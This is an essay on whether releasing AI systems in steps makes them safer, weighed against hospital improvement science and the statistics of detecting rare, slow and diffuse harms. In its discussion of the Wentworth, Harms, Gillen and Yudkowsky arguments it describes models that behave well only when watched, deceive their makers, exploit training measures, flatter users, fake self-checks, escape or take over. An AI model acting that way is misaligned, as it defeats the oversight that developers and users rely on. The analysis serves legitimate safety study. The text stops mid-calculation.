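# Iterative deployment as an AI safety strategy, judged by improvement science

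## What iterative deployment claims and what improvement science is

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in successive steps, learning from their use, and applying the lessons to the current system and the next. Some AI developers hold that this makes AI safer, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has argued this most explicitly. In each round, called a deploy-observe-adjust loop, a developer releases a system, watches what happens and changes it.

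Hospitals have run similar loops for decades. A ward team tries a new form or rule on a few patients, looks at the results, and keeps, alters or drops the change. Improvement science studies how to change working systems, mainly in health care, so that results get better and the people responsible can show the gain. Its practitioners have published a long record of what such loops caught and missed, which makes it possible to judge the AI developers' claim without waiting decades for a similar record on AI. Harms are hard to catch this way when they are rare, slow to appear, or spread thinly over many people.

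### OpenAI's claim

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, states the claim most fully. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any mental task as well as a person can) to arrive in one jump, from systems that solve toy problems to a system that changes the world. In that case, experience with today's systems would teach developers little about AGI, and they could only rehearse for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. The company now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

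OpenAI gives three reasons for releasing in steps: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to let people benefit from AI. Only the first can make a system safer. Time to adapt helps people cope with the system's effects, and the benefits would be a reason to release it even if nobody learned anything from the release.

OpenAI hopes to learn about a wide range of harms: misuse by people (phishing, surveillance, propaganda), misaligned AI (systems that act against human values, instructions or intent), and disruption of society (such as growing inequality and shifts in social norms). Phishing victims can complain, but nobody in particular is placed to report a shift in social norms.

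OpenAI states limits to the claim. Some future models may carry risks that their benefits do not justify, in which case the company may test them in secure settings, deploy them in constrained environments, restrict them to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed without releasing the AI itself. OpenAI also warns against assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will produce well-behaved systems without special effort, and it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This last caveat seriously weakens the claim, because OpenAI is conceding that lessons from the current system may not carry over, and the case for learning from that system depends on their doing so.

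OpenAI's later statements keep iterative deployment and add other safety measures. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote that OpenAI does not mean iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy and must also do technical work on alignment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) combines limited release with prior testing, close monitoring and the ability to roll a model back. According to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026), Altman told staff in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners before the public. The US government had requested that restriction.

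### GPT-2 and the dispute over its history

The practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI withheld the full model because it worried about malicious uses. MIT Technology Review reported that summer that in May the company had adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions on the way to the full one. A staged release widens access step by step, with a decision at each step to continue, pause or withdraw. The intervals between GPT-2 versions gave OpenAI and its research partners time to study risks and benefits.

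Six months into its staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI published a half-size version of the model and some lessons. More than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, and research partners at Cornell had found that synthetic text could convince readers. Hugging Face and one other developer of language models had adopted similar staged releases. By the time OpenAI released the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), other groups had already released bigger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

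In its 2025 statement, OpenAI used this episode as an example of its old way of thinking, which expected AI to advance in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at the company and taken part in the GPT-2 discussions, objected publicly, as reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was already iterative deployment, and that nobody had based the caution on a belief in sudden jumps. He also argued that if the company treats its past caution as a mistake, it will "just keep shipping" unless people worried about a release have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

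The dates mostly support Brundage's account of the history, although OpenAI withheld the model for the first three months and only then announced a staged release. In 2026, Altman partly agreed with Brundage. He called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

The burden of proof matters more, because it determines the purpose of a deployment loop. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for current systems but thinks OpenAI drew the wrong lesson from GPT-2. Nobody knew beforehand what the model would do once released. Releasing it in stages was a way to find out while OpenAI could still stop, and the harmless result does not show that the precaution was foolish. On this view, the strategy is sound only if developers use it partly to discover when to stop.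 However, GPT-2 is weak evidence for either side, because the feared wave of misuse never came and the episode therefore cannot show whether the staged release would have caught it.

Two outside critics in Nolan's article raised other concerns. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, but he doubted that OpenAI's new systems would always be so similar to the previous ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, said that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it.

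### From the factory to the ward

Improvement science began in manufacturing. In 1939 the American statistician Walter Shewhart proposed that factories arrange specification, production and inspection in a circle instead of a line, because the three steps correspond to forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and testing the hypothesis. W. Edwards Deming, who had edited the lectures behind Shewhart's book, took a revised version to Japan in 1950. *Circling Back* (Moen and Norman, 2010) lists its four steps: design the product, make it, sell it, then test it in service and find out what users think of it. The manufacturer then redesigns the product and repeats the steps. An AI company that releases a chatbot, studies its use and trains a successor follows Deming's 1950 cycle almost exactly.

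By 1993 Deming had arrived at a more demanding version, the Plan-Do-Study-Act (PDSA) cycle, in which people try out a change, preferably on a small scale, before they adopt it. Two years earlier, Moen and two colleagues had added a requirement that the planning step include a prediction and the theory behind it. Their reason, which is directly relevant to AI, was that people need to know whether a change will work under the different conditions they will meet later, and one successful test doesn't show that.

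In the Plan step of a present-day PDSA cycle, a team chooses a change, predicts its effect and decides what to measure. In the Do step, it makes the change on a small scale and writes down anything unexpected. In the Study step, it compares the result with the prediction. In the Act step, it adopts, adapts or drops the change and uses what it has learned to plan the next cycle.

*A primer on PDSA* (Leis and Shojania, 2017) describes eight such cycles at a hospital in Toronto. Staff suspected that urinary catheters stayed in patients too long, which can cause infection, injury and delirium. A one-day count confirmed this. Of 278 patients, 54 had a catheter, and only 17 of those had a good clinical reason for it. The team next predicted that the emergency department was the main source of the problem, but the charts showed that catheters left in too long on the wards contributed about as much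 as needless insertions. In the third cycle, the team planned to add a catheter question to the handover form between emergency and ward nurses. The plan failed within two weeks because the form never entered the medical record, so the team could not have measured whether anybody used it.

The team then turned to a standing order that would let ward nurses remove catheters without asking a doctor each time. Doctors agreed on the criteria but doubted that nurses could apply them consistently, so six nurses tried the order and found several problems in the instructions for care after removal. After the team fixed these, an audit of 18 consecutive patients showed that nurses were following the order. The team did not test whether catheter use fell until the eighth cycle. Over four weeks, catheter use was 7.9% on the wards with the order and 12.6% on similar control wards without it. To check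 for new harm, the team ran an electronic search for catheters that staff had reinserted within 48 hours, and found no case in which a nurse had removed one wrongly.

Seven of the eight cycles did not directly improve anything for patients, but they taught the team what would. In *The problem with Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles*, Reed and Card (2015) insist that a well-run cycle guarantees learning, but not the outcome people want. A cycle that shows a goal to be unreachable has succeeded. The failures they list include skipping the study step, pressing on despite obvious failure or severe side effects, and moving too quickly from a small test to full use.

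*The foundations of quality improvement science* (Reed, Davey and Woodcock, 2016) illustrates the case for starting small by comparing two ways of introducing an imaginary checklist for pneumonia care. One team spends five months designing the checklist and launches it across the hospital, then learns that emergency staff lack a piece of information the form requires. The other team tries the form on one patient and finds the same problem immediately, while there is still time to fix it. One patient is enough here because the example was built around a problem that any patient would reveal. A test that small would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in ten thousand patients.

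Many hospitals use these cycles within a wider scheme, the Model for Improvement, which three of Moen's colleagues set out in 1994. Before the first cycle, the team asks three questions: what it is trying to accomplish, how it will know that a change is an improvement, and what change could bring about the improvement. *Implementing strategies to prevent infections in acute-care settings* recounts how the scheme spread through American campaigns in the early 2000s. The second question is the difficult one for an AI developer, because someone has to choose the measure before the release, and that measure may not capture the harm.

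*Can quality improvement improve the quality of care?* (Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes local improvement projects, which aim to secure a change, from improvement science, which aims to evaluate and to advance knowledge. Of the 72 projects the review could assess in full, only 3 had all four of the method's key features. The same distinction applies to AI. A company that patches a fault has completed a project, but whether patching makes AI systems safe is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

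The most ambitious form of the idea is the learning health system, which the US Institute of Medicine put forward in 2007. It is a health service organised to learn continually from routine care and to change that care in response. In the Institute's words, staff should capture new knowledge as "an integral by-product of the care experience". Charles Friedman of the University of Michigan, who has helped to develop the concept, co-wrote *Learning Health Systems provide a glide path to safe landing for AI* with Curcin, Delaney and others. The paper describes a cycle in which data from practice become knowledge, the knowledge changes what clinicians do, and their work produces new data. One group of clinicians, patients, analysts and managers stays with a problem through the whole cycle, so the people who find a fault also fix it. Curcin and colleagues acknowledge that this is an ideal and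 that many institutions have built only parts of it.

### How far the comparison holds

Health care is a fair standard because its staff face the same difficulty as AI developers. They change a complicated system while people depend on it, they cannot predict from theory alone how the change will turn out, and delay harms the people the change would have helped. Evidence from medicine also directly supports the premise that testing before release misses problems. Curcin and colleagues note that diagnostic and predictive algorithms often perform worse in a new hospital than in the one where their training data came from, because patients and record-keeping differ.

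There are differences too, and most of them make the developer's task harder.

The most obvious difference is speed. Curcin and colleagues put the average period of use of a medicine in the UK at 37 years and the life cycle of a medical device at 18 months. Chatbot models are replaced even faster. A drug that a regulator has monitored for ten years is usually still prescribed, but a chatbot model studied for that long would no longer be in use.

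The two approaches can also differ in how many people a change reaches at once. The Toronto team went from six nurses to 18 patients to a few wards, and kept other wards unchanged for comparison. When a company switches all its users to a new model, it exposes them all to the model's faults at once and has no comparison group. A developer can avoid this by keeping some users on the old model or by starting with trusted partners, as OpenAI proposes for its riskiest models. But trusted partners are an unusual sample, and a few dozen companies testing a model on their own work will learn little about how it affects a lonely fifteen-year-old.

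Finally, an AI system may react to being watched. Hospitals have a mild form of this problem. Nurses may follow a rule more carefully in the week of an audit, but the catheters they use do not change when observed. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. A developer who saw fewer bad outputs after a correction would then not know whether the fault was gone or just did not appear under observation.

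### Rare, slow and diffuse harm

The catheter project dealt with a kind of harm that was relatively easy to work on. Needless catheters were common and visible to anyone, and a wrong removal would be apparent within two days. Three other kinds of harm are much harder.

A rare harm affects so few uses or users that it probably won't occur in a small trial. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 50,000. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 94% chance of having no cases, which would make the drug look safe.

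A slow harm appears long after exposure, often after the developer has released several newer versions. A trainee programmer who lets an AI assistant write all her code might find, three years later, that she cannot repair a program without it. By then, the developer may have retired the assistant she started with, and most of the developer's staff may have lost interest in it.

A diffuse harm is a small rise in a problem that is already common, so nobody can trace any single case to the cause. If late-night conversations with a chatbot raised the share of its users who sleep badly from 30% to 31%, that would be 10,000 more bad sleepers per million users. None of them could show that the chatbot was to blame, and few would think to complain.

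These categories overlap. A harm can be both slow and diffuse, as most of what OpenAI lists under social disruption would be. But rarity is less of an obstacle when the harm is so unusual without the exposure that a handful of cases points to the cause.

### Five conditions

"We learn from deployment" packs several claims into one. For a deploy-observe-adjust loop to make AI safe against a given harm, five things have to be true:

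1. The harm shows up in what the developer observes.
2. Someone traces it to the release.
3. The correction works, and does so without creating new harm.
4. The damage done in the meantime is tolerable and reversible.
5. The lesson carries over to the next, more capable system.

The Toronto team could check nearly all of these. Its members counted catheters directly, used control wards to attribute the drop in catheter use to the new order, and searched for wrongful removals. If a nurse had removed a catheter wrongly, it would have caused discomfort that a colleague could put right. The results needed to carry over only to other medical wards in the same hospital, where the team planned to extend the order.

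Each kind of harm makes different conditions harder to meet. The developer may never observe a rare harm while a release is small, and a diffuse harm may be present in the data for years without anyone attributing it to the model. Exposure to a slow harm continues until the first cases appear, and by then few people still use the system the developer is correcting. A correction can fail for any of these harms, particularly when the developer judges success by the same measure that prompted the fix.

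OpenAI argues for these conditions very unevenly in its 2025 statement. Its main premise, that progress is continuous, supports the condition that lessons carry over, though the company's own caution about "alignment by default" and Trager's doubt about large changes between systems both apply to it. Restricting release and keeping the option to withdraw a model can limit the damage done in the meantime. These measures help less when a company publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, because it cannot call back the copies. OpenAI offers mostly the expectation that real-world use provides valuable feedback as support for the conditions that the harm will be visible and that someone will connect it with the release. That expectation is reasonable for a fault that annoys users at once, but it would need a good deal of evidence in the case of the bad sleepers.

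## Arguments about when trial and error can make AI safe

The best reason to expect use to reveal faults is that tests before release can miss even large ones. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when the company validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in validation it had partly inferred sepsis from the treatment. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations, which its developers had apparently not expected users to have.

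Neither fault was rare or subtle. People discovered both by using the systems, because they had some way of checking the results. A patient with sepsis becomes visibly ill whatever the software predicted, and anyone talking to Bing could see that it had gone wrong.

### The case for small steps

Some defenders of iterative deployment regard AI as an ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, and expect its effects to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours. These defenders also expect a badly designed system to fail at minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, if a robot broke traffic laws to fetch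 paperclips faster, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Self-driving cars have followed this pattern. Their developers spent more than two decades on repeated rounds of deployment and improvement, because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

The same people doubt that anyone can predict most of AI's risks, so they want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to keep working after a shock. They would rather strengthen email filters than rely on a model to refuse to write phishing emails, because nothing in a request for a persuasive email shows whether it comes from a marketer or a scammer. Filters make the damage more tolerable. They also favour early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which help people see the damage.

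Slow adoption is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. It means that people take longer to start relying on AI, but it doesn't slow how quickly new models replace old ones for people who already do. Time alone also doesn't reveal diffuse harms. When a self-driving car injures someone, it is clear which company made the car, and regulators can take away the company's licence, as they did with Cruise. Critics have blamed social media feeds for many harms, but researchers still disagree about how far the feeds are responsible. It would be similarly hard to establish that a chatbot had made its users slightly lonelier.

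*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on the blog AI Futures Notes, makes a different case for release. The writer worries that holding models back creates a gap between the models AI companies use internally and those the public can use. Anthropic, for example, began using the first version of its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later.

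The writer argues that the danger starts inside the company, when staff use a new model for AI research and it helps to build a more capable successor. If the model has goals its makers did not intend, or serves only a handful of people, those goals or loyalties can shape the successor too. A safety check just before the successor's public release then comes too late, because the successor may be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, or escape.

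Meanwhile, everyone outside the company is studying weaker models. The eventual release is then a bigger jump that society has had less chance to prepare for, and until it happens a few people have the most powerful systems to themselves. The writer tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The writer also thinks that giving access only to selected partners would lose most of the benefits of public release, which counts against the limited releases OpenAI proposes for its riskiest models.

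According to the essay, holding a model back probably reduces catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, in the short term. Release also lets rival developers use the model in their own research or train their models on its outputs, which the writer considers plausibly the biggest drawback of release. thezvi similarly argues that ChatGPT's release mattered mainly because it set off a rush of interest and spending. Such effects do not depend on what a developer learns from its users.

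The argument against delay is a good reason to prefer frequent small releases to occasional large ones, but it doesn't show that anyone would notice a slow or diffuse harm after each release. Frequent releases also make a slow harm harder to trace to one model, because the people harmed will have used several by the time it appears.

### Wentworth's reasons why the loop fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the opposing case. He argues that humanity probably survives if people can see the problems with AI and fix them by trial and error, so if AI does kill everyone, it will most likely be in a situation where trial and error failed. He concludes that researchers who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on such situations. This is a reason to prioritize that research, but it does not show that trial and error usually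 fails, and it leaves open how well trial and error handles harms short of catastrophe.

Wentworth gives five reasons the loop might fail: a sudden jump in capability, a model that deceives its makers, corrections that hide problems, not knowing what to look for, and getting only what one measures. The first two are the best known, but he considers them less robust reasons than the others.

Wentworth illustrates hidden problems with the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting its errors. The dashboard looks better, but customers suffer the same failures as before. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train it to produce outputs that rate highly, similarly fixes some faults and favours those that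 raters overlook. The model does not have to be clever or scheming, because the training itself selects for faults that raters miss.

One objection is that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet civilisation has survived. Wentworth replies that the hidden problems tend to come out in a disaster, and that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century capabilities. This reply implies that people do eventually learn from lesser harms, but only after an accident. They could learn sooner by keeping a second measure that isn't tied to rewards. A hospital that disciplined nurses for every fall they reported would soon record fewer falls, but an auditor could find the missing ones by comparing the reports with patients' charts. How strongly training hides faults in practice is a question for experiments, including those on models that learn to please their grader.

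People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works, and he shares the plans online. He never asked whether someone could turn it into a bomb, and nothing prompted the AI to mention that someone could. Wide release generally helps with unasked questions, because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. With the generator, this is dangerous because anyone who discovers how to make the bomb already has the plans.

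Wentworth uses the example of a medieval lord to argue against relying on an AI to supply the missing questions. The lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the mixing is a ceremony that lets the enemy see from afar. He does not know enough chemistry to judge between them, and testing the powder would mean mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he cannot yet trust.

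Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, whose harm was both slow and diffuse. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of the fuel would have shown that benefit without the damage. Wentworth writes that a test would have had to run for decades at large scale to show the damage, and the fuel's public use became that test. Lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive. But a child who scores 97 on an intelligence test instead of 100 has no symptom to report, and nobody can say which children would have scored higher without the lead.

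The example fits his heading less well than he suggests. People knew lead was poisonous long before anyone added it to petrol, so they had good reason to ask what small doses would do to children. The effect was hard to measure because it was small and appeared late. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol, but the bans could not undo the damage to people who had grown up breathing the fumes.

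Wentworth takes his last argument from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But Christiano argues that nobody can use trial and error to help Bob judge whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because the helper gets no quick result showing whether the help was any good. Reducing reported crime differs from preventing crime in the same way. Christiano expects people to notice such differences and improve their measures for a while, until the systems involved become too complicated for that, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

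A chatbot developer who keeps every change that raises user ratings can make the product worse even as its ratings improve, because ratings can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

Still, Christiano's contrast is too sharp. An experimenter could test Bob's knowledge of the candidates before and after he talks to a chatbot, or ask him a year later whether he regrets his vote. These measures would detect a chatbot that persuaded people by misinforming them, although they are slow and incomplete and can't determine what kind of society Bob should want.

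### A careful laboratory's chances

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Wentworth in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Harms thinks that using trial and error to try to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would probably fail, whereas Wentworth is sure it would.

His essay describes an imaginary laboratory running thousands of copies of an AI about as capable as a brilliant person. The laboratory has trained the AI, imperfectly, to be corrigible, meaning that it lets the people in charge correct it or shut it down. Staff read its reasoning, inspect its internal workings and set traps for it, and the person it answers to is wise and cautious. Max Harms hopes that an AI in this state would look for faults in itself and report them, so that each round of correction would make it more corrigible.

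He then addresses Wentworth's reasons. He thinks watchful staff could probably notice a moderate jump in capability and shut the AI down, though they would fail if the jump were large enough. To deceive them, the AI would have to evade their scrutiny and overcome its own habit of reporting faults. He worries most about confusion over what corrigibility really means. Even then, he thinks staff could use the AI's ideas without falling for its rhetoric if they gave paraphrases of its writing to a sceptical panel of philosophers and researchers.

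Max Harms reduces the five reasons to three by treating hidden problems as a form of deception and bad measures as a form of confusion. He guesses that the chance of doom is 25% from a capability jump, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion. If these dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

The figure depends heavily on the assumption that the dangers are independent. With the same guesses, the chance of success could be as high as 30% if the dangers tend to occur together, and it could be zero if each tends to occur where the others do not. Max Harms presents the figure as thinking out loud. It also applies to an extremely careful project free of political and competitive pressure, so it is almost no guide to the chances of a company that releases products to the public while racing its rivals.

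In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth disputed the inference from good behaviour to good motives. He argued that developers can reward an AI for reports that sound as if it had searched its own mind for faults, but they cannot directly reward the search, and faking a search may be easier than doing one. He pointed out that today's models will settle on an answer and then invent a story about how they reached it.

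Max Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A student who passes harder and harder tests, with the teacher out of the room and no device to cheat with, very probably knows algebra, even though nobody has looked inside the student's head. Harms conceded that an AI's values are harder to test than its abilities, especially if it knows someone is watching. He argued that each test still gives some evidence.

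Wentworth thinks this way of reasoning fails in practice. When people cannot observe what they care about, they measure something easier, and they usually misunderstand how the two are related. He thinks they are about as likely to draw the wrong conclusion from the result as the right one. In his view, other fields make progress where they can avoid this problem, for instance because enough customers can recognise a bad product.

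Epic's sepsis tool gives some support to both men. As Wentworth would expect, the company thought it was measuring prediction but was partly measuring doctors' suspicions. But hospitals find out independently which patients had sepsis, and that exposed the mistake. Developers get no such independent result about a model's motives, unless researchers learn to read them from the model's internal workings.

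Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), explains why he expects progress to stall even if the AI wants to help. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. They quickly find and fix the leaks, but their customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once the ship passes every test on the lake, the builders learn nothing from further tests there and have to calculate the effects of waves and rust from theory. AI developers have no comparable theory. It is also tempting for them to make a fault disappear by training the model on examples of it, without finding out whether they have removed the cause.

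Gillen accepts that each fault fixed improves the odds, but expects the gains to level off quickly. He foresees one good outcome, in which engineers realise how bad they are at finding and fixing faults and push for a pause. This is close to thezvi's view that iterating is worthwhile if developers learn from it when to stop.

His argument is much stronger for future systems than for present ones. Developers can study the harms that today's chatbots already cause by releasing them to the public, and can go on learning under those real conditions for as long as they look. They can learn less from today's chatbots about how a far more capable system would behave.

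### One critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Max Harms works, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. His main examples come from space flight. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could correct mistakes after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the new code mistakenly overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no update to fix the error, and NASA never regained contact.

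An AI company's equivalent would be releasing a model that it could not withdraw, or one that interfered with attempts to correct it. The ability to roll back a model makes iterative deployment safer only while the company can still use it.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano had already objected that Yudkowsky often blurs the difference between having to get alignment right on the first critical try and being unable to learn anything from experiments before it. Christiano accepts that the critical try has to succeed, but he expects researchers to learn a lot beforehand.

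By 2026, at least, Yudkowsky explicitly said that earlier experience helps. NASA had learned from previous probes when it launched the Mars Observer in 1992, and without those lessons the mission might have failed even sooner than it did. NASA lost the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that NASA could not fully reproduce on Earth. With AI, he argues, the difference between safe tests and actual use is much greater, because researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill them. The way those systems behave is poor evidence of whether much more powerful ones can be trusted.

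In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a critic said that the real disagreement must be about how much of the earlier learning carries over, and that the essay's arguments could not settle this. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the question had always been whether people learn enough beforehand, not whether they learn anything. Both sides therefore treat the dispute as one about quantity, which historical analogies cannot resolve. Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) cites the moon landing as something people got right the first time, after practising in less dangerous but similar enough settings. The moon landing and the Mars Observer show that such preparation is sometimes enough and sometimes not, but we cannot infer from them how similar today's AI is to a superintelligence.

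Carlsmith defines the critical try more precisely, as the first time that AI could take over if it tried. Before then, developers might catch a weaker system trying to take over and learn from the attempt. He also suggests trying to prevent that moment by keeping power and defences spread widely enough that no single AI could ever take over. This extends the case for resilience to AI takeover, the most extreme risk. He thinks prevention becomes harder if many AI systems can work together, particularly if people depend on some of them to restrain the others.

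### Which arguments hospital evidence can test

These arguments cast doubt on different conditions that must hold for trial and error to work. Experience from health care is relevant to some of them but nearly useless for others.

| Reason for failure | Condition in doubt | What health care evidence can test |
|---|---|---|
| Correction hides problems | People see the harm | Whether reports of a problem fall while the problem continues |
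| Nobody knows what to look for | People see the harm and trace it | Whether monitoring finds harms that nobody predicted |
| The measure departs from the goal | People can tell whether a correction worked | Whether figures improve without any benefit to patients |
| The model deceives its makers | People see the harm | Almost nothing |
| Capability jumps suddenly | Lessons carry over, and people can act in time | Whether a change that works in one hospital works in another |
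| A failure ends the experiment | People can reverse the damage | Whether staff can undo ordinary harm, but nothing about extinction |

A deceptive model may hide its effects when someone is checking, which drugs and the catheters in Toronto do not do. We would therefore learn little about monitoring such a model from years of success in monitoring drugs.

Hospital failures also leave people who can learn from them. After a fatal error, the hospital stays open, staff can investigate, and the next patient may get better care. Every medical reform that followed a disaster depended on this, so the history of medicine provides no evidence about failures that nobody survives.

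Whether lessons carry over from one AI model to the next is an intermediate case. If changes that worked in one hospital often fail in another, lessons from one model may also fail to hold for its successor. Finding that such changes rarely fail would give only limited reassurance, because two hospitals are probably much more alike than a chatbot and a superintelligence.

Hospital evidence is most useful for harms that are rare, slow or diffuse but involve no deception or catastrophe. If hospitals miss such harms even though no one is trying to hide them, AI developers have good reason to worry about missing them too. But developers can keep a complete record of what a model wrote and rerun the same conversation with a corrected version, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

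## The statistics of finding rare, slow and diffuse harms

A complete record of conversations is useful only if it covers enough harmed users for someone to notice the harm. The number of users and the length of time needed depend on the kind of harm. In a hypothetical example, a company tries a new chatbot on 3,000 pilot users for two months, sees no harm, and releases it to 100 million people. It then ships a new version every two months.

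### What a clean pilot rules out

Suppose the chatbot can cause a serious injury that anyone would recognise, and each user has the same small chance, p, of suffering it during the two months. One user escapes with probability 1 − p, so all n pilot users escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean pilot becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean pilot would happen only 5% of the time:

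(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n users without a case, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The rule works well for any n above 30.

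For the 3,000 pilot users, the bound is 1 in 1,000. At a rate just below that, nearly 100,000 of the 100 million users would be injured. Doubling the pilot's size halves the bound.

| Users watched without a case | Highest rate not excluded | Injuries at that rate among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
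| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

The company could make its pilot look better by counting conversations instead of users. If each of the 3,000 users held 100 conversations, the rule of three would give a bound of 1 in 100,000 per conversation, based on 300,000 conversations. That is fair if the fault occurs at random across conversations. But if the injury depends on the person, as it would if the chatbot fed the delusions of someone prone to psychosis, the pilot had only 3,000 chances to include such a person, and fewer if the company recruited from its enthusiastic customers.

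The bound is the highest rate that the pilot failed to exclude, so it is a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that adopting such upper limits out of caution may lead to errors in later decisions, and advises people to include what they already know. Suppose the previous version injured about 1 user in 50,000, and the company weights that knowledge as if it had watched 50,000 users and seen one injury. Adding 3,000 users with no injuries moves the estimate only to 1 in 53,000. The pilot then adds almost no information, and the company's confidence depends on the new version being like the old one.

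### Scale finds the harm and multiplies it

If the true rate were 1 in 50,000, the company would, by the same rule, have to watch 150,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. It would expect three injuries in two months if it released the chatbot to 150,000 people, and 2,000, or about 33 a day, if it released it to all 100 million at once. In the larger release, the first three would occur within a few hours.

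Full release finds the injury far sooner, but the company still has to recognise the pattern, find the cause and fix it. If that takes two weeks, about 470 people are injured in the meantime. In the release to 150,000 people, fewer than one injury would be expected over the same two weeks. A staged release detects harm more slowly but exposes fewer people while the company investigates, which is usually a good trade for severe injuries.

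These figures assume that the company hears of every case. If only one injured user in 20 reports it, the company needs 3 million users to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, and by then about 60 people have been injured. One report may not make anyone suspect the chatbot.

### A small rise in a common problem

Suppose that 2.0% of people like the chatbot's users seek treatment for anxiety each year, and that using the chatbot raises this to 2.2%. Among 100 million users, that is 200,000 more people seeking treatment each year.

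To detect the rise, the company could follow a group of users and a similar group of non-users for a year. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and a chance of only 5% of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of people it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, because chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard deviations, in either direction, one time in 20. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for a real difference to exceed that threshold four times in five. With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.022, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0215 = 0.0411, and the squared difference is 0.000004. Dividing the bracket by the squared difference gives about 10,280, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 80,600 people per group.

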